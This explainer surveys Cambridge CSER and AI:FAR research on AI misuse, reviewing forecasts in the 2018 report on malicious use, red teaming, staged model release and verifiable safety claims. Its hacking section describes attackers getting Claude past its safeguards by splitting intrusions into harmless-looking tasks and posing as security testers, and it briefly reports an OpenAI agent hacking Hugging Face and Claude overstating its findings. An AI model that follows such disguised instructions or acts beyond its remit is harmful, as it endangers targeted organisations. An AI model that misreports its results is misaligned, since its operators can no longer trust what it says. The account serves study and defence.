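# AI risk, misuse and governance research at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

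## What is CSER, and who does its work on AI?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a Cambridge University research centre that studies threats to human survival and ways to reduce them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its subjects. CSER's researchers have written about how criminals and hostile governments could use AI, and about how the companies that build it could show outsiders that they work safely. Some of them now advise governments. The 60 experts who advise the European Commission on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's first executive director, as their chair.

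An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation would not recover. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) states on its *About us* page that it aims to reduce the risk of extinction or civilisational collapse. Even the Black Death, which killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, falls short of the definition because European societies recovered. Much of what CSER's researchers write about AI also concerns less severe harms, such as fraud and hacking.

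### Founding and range

Martin Rees, Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn founded CSER in 2012. Rees was then the Astronomer Royal, and Price was the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge. Tallinn had co-founded Skype and was later an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Rees had argued that this is the first of the Earth's roughly 45 million centuries in which one species holds the planet's future in its hands. The founders wanted to "steer a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards ensuring that humanity has a long-term future. Stephen Hawking joined their advisory panel. CSER was mostly a plan until its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015.

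The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies biological, environmental and AI risks, as well as the general problem of managing extreme risks from technology. It reports more than thirty workshops, on subjects including the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population faster than they would by ordinary inheritance). Workshops it helped organise at the Vatican contributed to the papal encyclical on climate change.

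CSER's early role in AI was to bring people together. In 2015 it helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter supporting research on safe and beneficial AI. Thousands of research leaders signed the letter. In 2016 CSER launched a second Cambridge centre to study AI full time.

### How CSER, CFI and AI:FAR fit together

That second centre is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). It began with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust and has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. CFI has a narrower remit than CSER in that it studies only AI. But according to the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge body that links researchers with policymakers, it also looks beyond the technology's dangers to its opportunities, in both the short and long term.

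Since 2023 both centres have belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with a third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh was CSER's acting director until 2023, when the historian Matthew Connelly took over. According to the institute's *Sonja Amadae* page, the director since March 2025 has been S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war and on how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks.

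Most of the AI research CSER takes part in comes from AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme it runs jointly with CFI. AI:FAR is a team, not a separate centre, so its members hold posts at CSER, CFI or both. For example, under CSER's job advertisement *Research Associate in AI risk and foresight*, CSER would employ the new researcher, who would work in the AI:FAR team with colleagues including staff of CFI, the "sister centre".

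John Burden, a computer scientist, is an extreme case because he works in all three of the Institute's centres. According to the Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *John Burden* profile, he is a fellow there, co-directs a CFI programme called Kinds of Intelligence, and holds a senior research post at CSER. The affiliation under an author's name is therefore a weak guide to which group did the work. Two colleagues on one project can sign as CSER and CFI, and the same person can sign differently from one year to the next. On the larger reports, most authors worked outside Cambridge.

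The focus of AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR) has changed as AI has developed. Around 2020 its members wrote about AI in the response to Covid-19, and later about AI in farming. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed "canaries", research milestones that would warn that a much larger advance was near. On its *Research themes* page, the team now says its work focuses heavily on powerful general-purpose AI systems and the organisations that develop them. Unlike older systems, which did one kind of task, general-purpose systems such as chatbots can do many.

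In *Futures and foresight*, the AI: Futures and Responsibility team argues for starting early because AI is advancing quickly, distant possibilities can become pressing problems at short notice, and the norms people set now will shape what follows. This helps explain why a centre that studies extinction spends time on fraud and hacking. Rules and habits that deal with present misuse may still be in force when AI systems are much more powerful.

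### Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin and Belfield

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin. From 2011 to 2014 he managed a programme at Oxford on the impacts of future technology. According to the Centre for Science and Policy's page *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he led the establishment of CSER with its founders from 2013 to 2015, led its major research projects until 2020, and was acting director from 2021 to 2023. He also helped to set up CFI. He studies how frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is governed and how it affects relations between states. Cooperation with China is a recurring theme of his work, and he has co-chaired the international governance programme of the World AI Conference.

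He now works mainly at CFI. In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page listed him as associate director and programme director at CFI. He directs the AI:FAR programme. The institute also listed him at CFI when it announced the EU panel's Cambridge members that summer. He is still a research affiliate at CSER.

Shahar Avin studies ways to prevent catastrophic risks. His methods include workshops and agent-based models, which are computer simulations in which many actors each follow their own rules. He was co-lead author of two of the best-known reports in the field, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). With Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, he also wrote *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), part of a line of work in which participants act out the decisions of governments, companies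 and other groups as AI advances. Players respond to each other's moves, which is meant to bring out interactions that a lone forecaster might miss.

Avin is still at CSER. In May 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Shahar Avin* page listed him as an assistant research professor there. In May 2024, CSER announced that he would join the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, AISI) on secondment to lead a programme of research grants. The announcement gave no end date for the secondment, and the 2026 page mentions only his Cambridge post.

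Before joining CSER, Haydn Belfield worked in Parliament as a researcher for a Labour member of the shadow cabinet, and was the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the use of evidence in doing good. He joined CSER in January 2017 as a research associate and academic project manager. Most of his publications concern AI and security, including the governance of compute, the computing power (chiefly chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. His doctoral thesis on arms control, *Bombs, Bugs, Bytes and Bots*, examines why some agreements on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons worked better than others, and what their record implies for international rules on AI, according to his University of Oxford page.

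It is less clear whether Belfield was still at CSER in late 2026. Oxford's page still gave CSER as his employer in May 2026, as did the member list in the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* in August. That list is unreliable, though, because it omits both Avin and the centre's own director. The Institute's May 2026 staff list omits Belfield, but it also omits two CSER assistant professors, Charlotte Hammer and Alexandru Marcoci.

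### The wider team

Several of AI:FAR's other researchers work on evaluation, the study of what AI systems can do and where they fail. José Hernández-Orallo wrote the prize-winning book *The Measure of All Minds*, directs a programme on AI evaluation and sits on the EU panel. He has also worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on how to measure a system's generality separately from its ability, so that a system that does many easy tasks is not confused with one that does a few hard ones. Burden develops methods for testing the capabilities and limits of general-purpose systems. Kerry McInerney has led a project with Belfield on how AI affects international politics.

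These names come from the programme's list on the *AI: Futures and Responsibility* page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which in September 2025 mixed present and former members. The list also included Eleanor Drage, Jonnie Penn, Beryl Pong and Apolline Taillandier, who all still held CFI posts in May 2026. Others on it have left, including Whittlestone in 2021. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher who studies consciousness and the cognitive abilities of AI, took a job at Google DeepMind starting in May 2026, according to the student newspaper Varsity (*Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*).

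Two colleagues not on that list do related work. Lorenzo Pacchiardi of CFI is a third Cambridge member of the EU panel. At CSER, Marcoci studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions, as the Institute for Technology and Humanity reported when he joined the faculty.

### Three sources of harm

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that people can use the same system for good or harm. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help a company fix its products or help an intruder break into them. Simple bans are unattractive because they would also take the program away from defenders, who would probably comply more often than attackers.

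Malicious use, or misuse, is the deliberate use of AI to harm the security of people, groups or societies. For example, a fraudster might clone a woman's voice from a video, then phone her parents and beg for money. The software works as its makers intended, and the harm comes from the person using it.

In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the system does something that neither its makers nor its users wanted. The software in a driverless car might fail to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road, and so not brake in time. Better engineering and more testing might prevent this, but arresting criminals would not.

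Harm can also come from pressures that no single actor intends, most clearly in a race. Suppose two companies have each built a powerful new model and would like six more months to test it. Each fears that the other will release first and take the customers, so both release early, and the flaws that testing would have found reach the public. Each made a reasonable choice given what it expected of its rival, but both would have preferred that they both wait. Telling either company to be more careful achieves little, because a company that waits alone loses customers to the other.

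To get out of the race, the companies need to change what they can expect of each other. They might agree to wait, although competition law may prevent rivals from coordinating. *AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Belfield, examines this tension. Any such agreement also depends on trust. A company has less reason to rush if it can check that its rival is still testing. This is one use for a verifiable claim, which is a statement by an AI developer that outsiders can check with evidence.

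Real cases often mix the three sources of harm. A rushed release may have weak safeguards that a criminal then exploits. The distinction still helps in reading the Cambridge work, because a remedy for one source can leave the others untouched or make them worse. For instance, publishing a model's full details lets outside researchers find errors that might cause accidents, but it also gives those details to anyone who wants to misuse the model.

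### Main AI publications

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Avin, Belfield and their colleagues, in varying combinations and mostly with authors from other institutions, produced the following works.

- *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018)
- *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018)
- *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020)
- *Activism in the AI Community* (2020)
- *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020)
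- *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020)
- *Filling Gaps in Trustworthy Development of AI* (2021)
- *AI & Antitrust* (2021)
- *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023)
- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024)
- *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024)

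## What did the 2018 report on malicious use argue, and were its forecasts right?

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to attack people, and how others could stop them. They expected AI to make attacks cheaper, more numerous and better targeted. Much of this has happened in hacking and fraud, though mostly after the five years their forecasts covered. Their forecasts about drones and political persuasion have been less accurate, and they wrote very little about biology.

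### How the report was made

The report grew out of the workshop "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants worked through possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and feasible. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all participants and outside experts.

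The final version of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to its summary page. Four were at CSER: Avin, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Haydn Belfield and Simon Beard. The names appear in order of contribution, with Avin's second. Two of the OpenAI authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, whose reports on misuse now provide much of the evidence for judging the forecasts.

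The report covered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years, meaning by early 2023. Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke more loosely of "the next five to ten years" in the University of Cambridge's publicity piece, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. CSER's summary of a follow-up article, *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019), again gave five years.

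They left out accidents, which other researchers were already studying. They also set aside races between developers, and indirect threats such as mass unemployment.

### From six properties to three changes

The argument starts from six properties of AI that matter for security.

- AI is dual-use. A drone that delivers parcels needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives.
- AI systems are often efficient and scalable. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. It is scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. One face-recognition program can watch many camera feeds for far less than the wages of human watchers.
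- AI can exceed human ability, as it already did in chess and Go.
- AI can increase anonymity and psychological distance. An attacker who sends a machine need not be there or look at the victim.
- AI spreads fast. Other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks.
- AI systems have weaknesses of their own. For instance, an attacker might corrupt the data from which a system learns, or alter a picture of a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it.

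The authors used these to predict three changes if defences did not keep up. The first was that existing threats would expand. Cheap software that anyone can copy lets more people carry out a given attack, and lets each of them do it more often. It also makes some victims worth attacking who were not worth the trouble before. Anonymity and distance might also make people more willing to attack.

The report also forecast new threats. Some would depend on abilities that people lack, such as steering every drone in a large swarm at once. Others would exploit weaknesses in the defenders' own AI. For example, if many robots ran the same software, a single attack could make them all fail.

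Finally, the authors expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI.

Phishing, in which fraudsters send messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords, shows how attacks could become both more effective and more numerous. Suppose one fraudster sends 100,000 identical messages and 0.01% succeed, catching 10 people. Another studies 100 people closely and writes to each one, posing as a colleague. One message in ten succeeds, so this fraudster also catches 10 people, but with far more work per message. If software could tailor 100,000 messages automatically and 1% succeeded, they would catch 1,000 people, a hundred times as many, even though each message would be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the second fraudster's.

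Some early evidence supported this. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tweets to suit each recipient's interests, and a high proportion of recipients clicked on the links in them.

### Three scenarios and four recommendations

The authors illustrated their argument with short stories about digital, physical and political security. In one digital story, large companies and some governments use AI to find flaws in their own software. A year or two later, criminal gangs adopt the same methods and spread a program that locks people's devices until they pay. Up-to-date computers mostly withstand it, but older phones and household gadgets do not, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. The countermeasure that stops the spread ruins millions more devices.

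In the physical story, an assassin hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same make as those used at a finance ministry. The robot sweeps floors alongside the others until it recognises the minister, and then the bomb goes off. In the political story, the attacker is a government. A man posts angry complaints about corruption and buys materials for a protest, and the police come for him at work because a prediction system has marked him as a threat.

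The report made four recommendations: policymakers should work closely with technical researchers; AI researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on; the field should borrow proven methods from areas such as computer security; and more kinds of people should join the discussion. Its more specific ideas, including red teaming and less openness about some research, were mostly topics for further study.

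### Attack and defence

The authors did not settle whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in the longer run. Defensive software also scales. When Google improves its spam filter, for example, it can protect all its users. But governments and large corporations would get the best defences first, so the authors inferred that the most destructive attacks, such as those on facilities holding weapons of mass destruction, were also the least likely. Small firms, poorer states and individuals would depend on whatever protection was built into the products they used.

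*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was more pessimistic about physical attacks. It forecast that attackers would gain an advantage for a while, because a drone can strike anywhere, while radar, nets and guards are expensive and protect one place at a time.

They also thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting machines from hacking. Even security experts fall for well-tailored messages, and most users remained vulnerable to simple attacks despite years of warnings. A software company can repair a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, but people's tendency to trust can't be fixed that way. If victims also couldn't identify their attackers, the authors feared persistent low- to medium-level attacks that would erode trust within and between societies.

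### How to score forecasts without probabilities

The scenarios can't be proved wrong, because they describe possible attacks and give no probabilities. The main predictions apply only if defences prove inadequate, so the authors could have credited a decade with few attacks to good defences. They acknowledged in the report that the scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", that some might prove impossible within five years, and that others were already happening on a small scale.

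That is a fair defence of the stories, and the report should not be faulted because its story of a cleaning robot killing a minister has not come true. But the defence does not cover the report's general claims, which it introduced with "we expect" and published under a subtitle that begins with "Forecasting". Events could have gone against those claims, for example if attacks had become easier to trace. The general claims and their timing are therefore a better test of the report's forecasts than the stories are.

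### Hacking

In 2018 the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although they warned that the evidence might not show whether an attack used AI, human labour or simple automation. They thought AI attacks would come soon. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents expected them within 12 months.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an intrusion that AI had largely carried out, more than seven years after the 2018 report. In September 2025 the company caught a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group's software split each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the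 targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the operator took two to ten minutes to review the one to four hours of work Claude had done to find and exploit a flaw.

This fits the forecast that AI would multiply what a few attackers can do. However, the group got into only a handful of its targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

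During 2026 some attackers came to need people less. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google also found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and believed AI had helped to develop the exploit, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. By September its chief analyst was willing to assume that every attacker used AI in some way, ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reported. But Google had still not seen an attack that AI ran from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* that month.

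By November it had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) described a system that compares widely used software before and after security updates, works out what flaw each update fixed, and attacks without human help. This is close to the technology in the ransomware story, although the attackers seem to have targeted French websites rather than millions of phones. Google also counted 22 cases in August 2026 in which hackers exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count does not show how many of those flaws AI had found.

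On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned of attacks with such tools on governments, police and critical infrastructure around the world, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" incidents, but it gave no figure and did not separate attempts from break-ins. In one campaign hackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine. Switzerland confirmed five attacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). The Swiss figures don't give a reliable success rate, since failed attacks often go unnoticed.

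CISA's description supports the prediction that existing threats would expand, because the attackers use familiar methods against familiar flaws, but faster and against more organisations at once.

The prediction that more people could mount serious attacks has also proved fairly accurate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran a workshop for producing software exploits. However, Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and said they were not typical, according to a news report carried by the Florida radio station WDBO. Expertise also still matters to some extent. After studying 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse,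 Anthropic concluded that what now distinguishes the most dangerous attackers is how well they organise AI tools into an operation, rather than their technical skill.

It is less clear that attacks have become harder to trace. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that AI agents leave distinctive traces, and Google's analysts thought the automated tools gave up stealth for speed. But it is easier to notice an attack than to name the attacker. Google found Russian-language comments in the code but did not name a group or state. Anthropic could say more about the 2025 spies because they used its model through accounts it could inspect. Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no such records with a company, and the system Google found used some models of this kind.

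Attackers exploit weaknesses in AI, as the authors expected. One method on their list, copying a model's abilities by sending it many questions and studying the answers, became more common in late 2025, according to Google findings reported by iAfrica. The spies who misused Claude used a simpler method, telling it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. This complicates the authors' contrast between people and machines, because people can also deceive a machine that understands language.

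### Fraud, drones and persuasion

The report's forecast about fraud by impersonation was one of its better ones. The authors saw no obvious reason why artificial voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones, and thought that chatbots might eventually pass for another person on a video call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about US$25 million after a video call in which they faked the company's finance chief and other colleagues. This happened about a year after the report's five-year forecast period ended.

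AI has also helped with more ordinary deception. In the last quarter of 2025, attackers used AI to research and manipulate their victims faster, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) found. A year later, India's cybersecurity agency warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). This evidence doesn't show what share of all fraud now depends on AI.

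Drones have become much more important, but mostly as weapons used by armies. The authors worried particularly about individuals and small groups who might turn commercial drones into self-guided weapons. In Ukraine both sides have used cheap drones in enormous numbers, but people have controlled them for most of the war. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that Anthropic stopped some work on weapons software. Still, the part of the report about lone attackers with autonomous robots has the least evidence behind it.

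*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* correctly forecast that political fakes would become cheap to make. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Anthropic's 2026 cases also include influence campaigns and state surveillance, both of which the report forecast.

However, the report seems to have put too much weight on personal tailoring. It described systems that would find the right message for each voter at the right moment. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with the models changed people's views, but fitting the arguments to the individual added little. Training a model to persuade and having it pack its answers with information made more difference.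 Tailoring may therefore help much less in elections than in the phishing example.

### What the report underrated

The authors mostly pictured specialised tools, such as one program to find software flaws and another to write phishing messages. They underestimated how soon a single general-purpose model would do all of this. They foresaw powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, but discussed them as a longer-term prospect. The tools in the FBI's warning already come close to this. As The Hacker News explained, the operator sets a goal, and the system divides it into steps and chooses each next move.

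Such systems also make the report's distinction between misuse and accidents harder to apply. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently without aiming at specific targets. An incident like that falls outside the report's scope, although it can do similar damage to a criminal attack.

Biology is the largest gap in the 2018 report. It mentions biology only for comparison, as a field whose long experience with dual-use research AI researchers could learn from, and none of its scenarios involves a biological weapon. By September 2026, Anthropic listed biological misuse among seven areas of harm. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, scientific researchers had used the company's models to develop such weapons. A news report carried by WDBO was more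 cautious, describing research that could have led to them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models available before 2023 were much weaker, so the 2018 report probably missed little within its five-year horizon by leaving biology out. The trial is less reassuring about present risks, because models have improved since mid-2025 and trained scientists already have many of the laboratory skills that novices lack.

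## How should AI developers test, publish and back up their safety claims?

CSER's researchers and their co-authors wanted AI developers to attack their own systems before criminals did, think about misuse before publishing, and give outsiders evidence for their safety claims. By late 2026 the large developers routinely attacked their own models, but outsiders still had to take many of their safety claims on trust.

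### Red teaming

In computer security, an organisation can test whether hackers could break in by asking a "red team" to try. The team may be outside experts, the organisation's own staff or both, and they attack its real systems within limits that prevent lasting damage. Sometimes a "blue team" of defenders tries to stop them. For example, a red team might send staff a fake message from the IT department, log in to the payroll system with a password that someone sends back, and stop before changing anything. The organisation then fixes whatever let them in.

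Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to prioritize red teaming, especially for critical systems. Participants in their 2017 workshop considered it clearly valuable.

AI red teams need subject knowledge as well as hacking skills. For instance, a team needs someone who knows chemistry to find out whether a chatbot gives useful advice about poisons. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) found that most AI red teams worked inside large companies and government laboratories and rarely shared their experience. They suggested that an independent body could run the exercises, partly because competition law can make it risky for rivals to cooperate directly.

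A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed one is only limited evidence that the system is safe. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail at random once in 1,000 attempts, and a red team makes 500 attempts. The team has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, chance of seeing no failures. If the public then makes a million attempts, about 1,000 will succeed. In general, a team that sees no failures in *n* attempts can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 0.6%. Even this bound assumes that real attackers behave like the red team, but they look for methods the team did not think of.

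By 2023 researchers also wanted to test for abilities that are dangerous even when a model works properly, such as skill at finding software flaws. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model could do extreme harm, for example through hacking or manipulation, and whether it was inclined to. Developers would run the tests during training and before release, and use the results to decide whether to go ahead. Avin was one of 21 authors, so it is unclear how much he contributed. Like red teaming, these tests can miss an ability that a model has but the testers fail to bring out.

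### Options between open and closed

In 2018 most AI researchers published their methods, and often their code, by default, which helped attackers as well as other researchers. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results, and suggested studying several possible arrangements.

One option was a risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas such as hacking, as already happens in biotechnology. The authors weren't sure whether AI was important enough yet to justify this. Another was central access, in which customers use a model through its provider and never receive a copy. The provider can then watch for abuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the spies it caught in 2025. But the authors doubted this would work for long if cheaper computing let more people build their own models. Researchers could also share risky work only with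 a vetted group. For example, a tool that finds software flaws might go only to trusted defenders who keep it secure.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI soon tried some of these ideas. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. It released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), not the full version with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing.

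In May OpenAI revised its position and adopted what it called a "staged release" of GPT-2, according to MIT Technology Review. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the nine-month delay gave them time to study each version before releasing the next. Meanwhile, four partner institutions studied the larger models. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fooled people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use GPT-2. In August OpenAI said it could still change its plans in response to a partner's findings or misuse of the version it had just released.

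OpenAI's staff watched public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct evidence of it. Most of these people seemed to lack the skills to do much harm. The staff could not rule out misuse by more capable groups, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The lack of visible misuse therefore doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous. The delay also didn't keep the technology out of circulation, since students at Brown University copied the work and published a similar model. A student in Munich had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

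OpenAI did not name the 2018 report in the text of its announcement, and Solaiman and colleagues left it out of their reference list. But many of the same people were involved. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei helped write both the 2018 report and the announcement, and Haydn Belfield commented on a draft of the final GPT-2 report. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard wrote that the 2018 report's lead author was heavily involved in the decision. This makes some influence likely, though the same people might have made the same decision without having written the report.

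### What to release, when and to whom

The 2018 report's influence is easier to trace in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone, who was then at CFI. They cited the report when they defined their subject, the deliberate misuse of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues cited their paper in turn.

Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the debate had become too focused on "open" versus "closed". Researchers could also choose what to release, when, and to whom. A team that has built a voice-cloning program could publish a paper but withhold the code, delay release until phone companies have made it harder to fake a caller's number, or give the program only to people it has vetted.

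The right choice depends partly on who might misuse the work. A finished program helps people with no technical skill, while code or a trained model mostly helps those who know how to adapt it. Sometimes the idea alone is a hazard, because it alerts criminals to something new to them. Precautions can therefore conflict. A public warning about cloned voices might persuade phone companies to act but also give fraudsters the idea.

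The paper describes several ways restrictions could fail. Two pieces of research that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. Progress may be so gradual that no single paper seems worth withholding. If some groups hold back, others may publish anyway and gain an advantage. Release is also hard to undo, which the paper compares to a ratchet.

Even a cautious release can lead to a leak. In 2022, Stability AI first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on the company's servers. Someone leaked the trained model 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Giving more researchers early access allows better study of a model, but it also creates more opportunities for leaks.

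### The case for openness

Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $100,000, so withholding it would keep it from small organisations for a while, but not from a foreign government that wanted to influence an election. He thought the only practical defence against such a campaign was to detect and answer it with similar tools, and that this would work better if many people had them. He also thought people needed to try the technology to understand its limits.

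Still, Howard said he did not know what OpenAI should have done, and he did not conclude that it should have released everything at once. Computer security researchers usually warn those affected before they publish a flaw, and he did not want AI researchers to abandon that habit.

Secrecy also makes claims of danger hard to test. The digital-rights group EFF, one of the institutions behind the 2018 report, criticised how OpenAI handled the release, regardless of whether it was right to withhold the model. EFF saw risks in hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. Ovadya and Whittlestone added that secrecy could cause needless panic and leave a few research groups in control of how the technology developed.

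Companies may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a company that sells access to a model has good reason not to give it away, even if nobody could misuse it. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues warned companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse when their real concern was competition. They also asked companies to give their reasons publicly, which helps only if outsiders can check those reasons.

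### Claims that outsiders can check

By 2019 more than 80 organisations had adopted principles for ethical AI, but it was often unclear what they would do differently as a result. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by 59 authors, asked how developers could make claims that others could verify. It is almost impossible to check a claim like "We take safety seriously", but much easier to check one like "An outside team tested this model for two weeks, and we fixed nine of the eleven flaws it found", provided that someone independent can see the records.

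The 2020 report proposed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms. The institutional ones were red teaming, bounties, outside audits and incident sharing, which would give more people the chance and a reason to look for problems. The software mechanisms included audit trails (records of how developers built and tested a system), better ways of explaining a model's outputs, and methods of training on private data without exposing it. On hardware, the report recommended more secure AI chips, precise measurements of how much computing power a project used, and government funding for academics' computing so that they could check companies' results.

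Avin and eleven co-authors summarised and updated this work in *Science* in 2021. Two of them worked for OpenAI, so the paper was partly an insiders' view of how to hold companies like theirs to account. The paper mostly set aside developers' motives. This matters because a company can prove a narrow claim, such as that it deletes users' conversations, and still release a model that helps hackers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report, likewise says that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy development, and that laws and their enforcement matter greatly.

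### Bounties, audits and incident sharing

Under a bounty scheme, a developer pays outsiders who find problems in a system it has released. Software companies already did this for security flaws, which gave them time to fix a flaw before the details became public. Avin and colleagues wanted to extend bounties to bias and safety. At the time, much of what the public knew about harm from AI came from academics and journalists, who had limited access to the companies they studied and often poor relations with them. In July 2021 Twitter offered rewards for finding bias in the software that cropped users' pictures.

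The developer usually decides which problems qualify for a bounty and how much to pay, so a researcher who finds a serious problem outside the rules may get nothing. Bounties for released systems also come too late to prevent the first harm, and Avin and colleagues stressed that developers should still do more testing before release.

An audit can cover things that outsiders never see, such as training data. The auditor examines confidential records, then either confirms the developer's claims or publishes findings that don't reveal private details. This depends on good audit trails, because an auditor can do little to check where training data came from if nobody recorded it.

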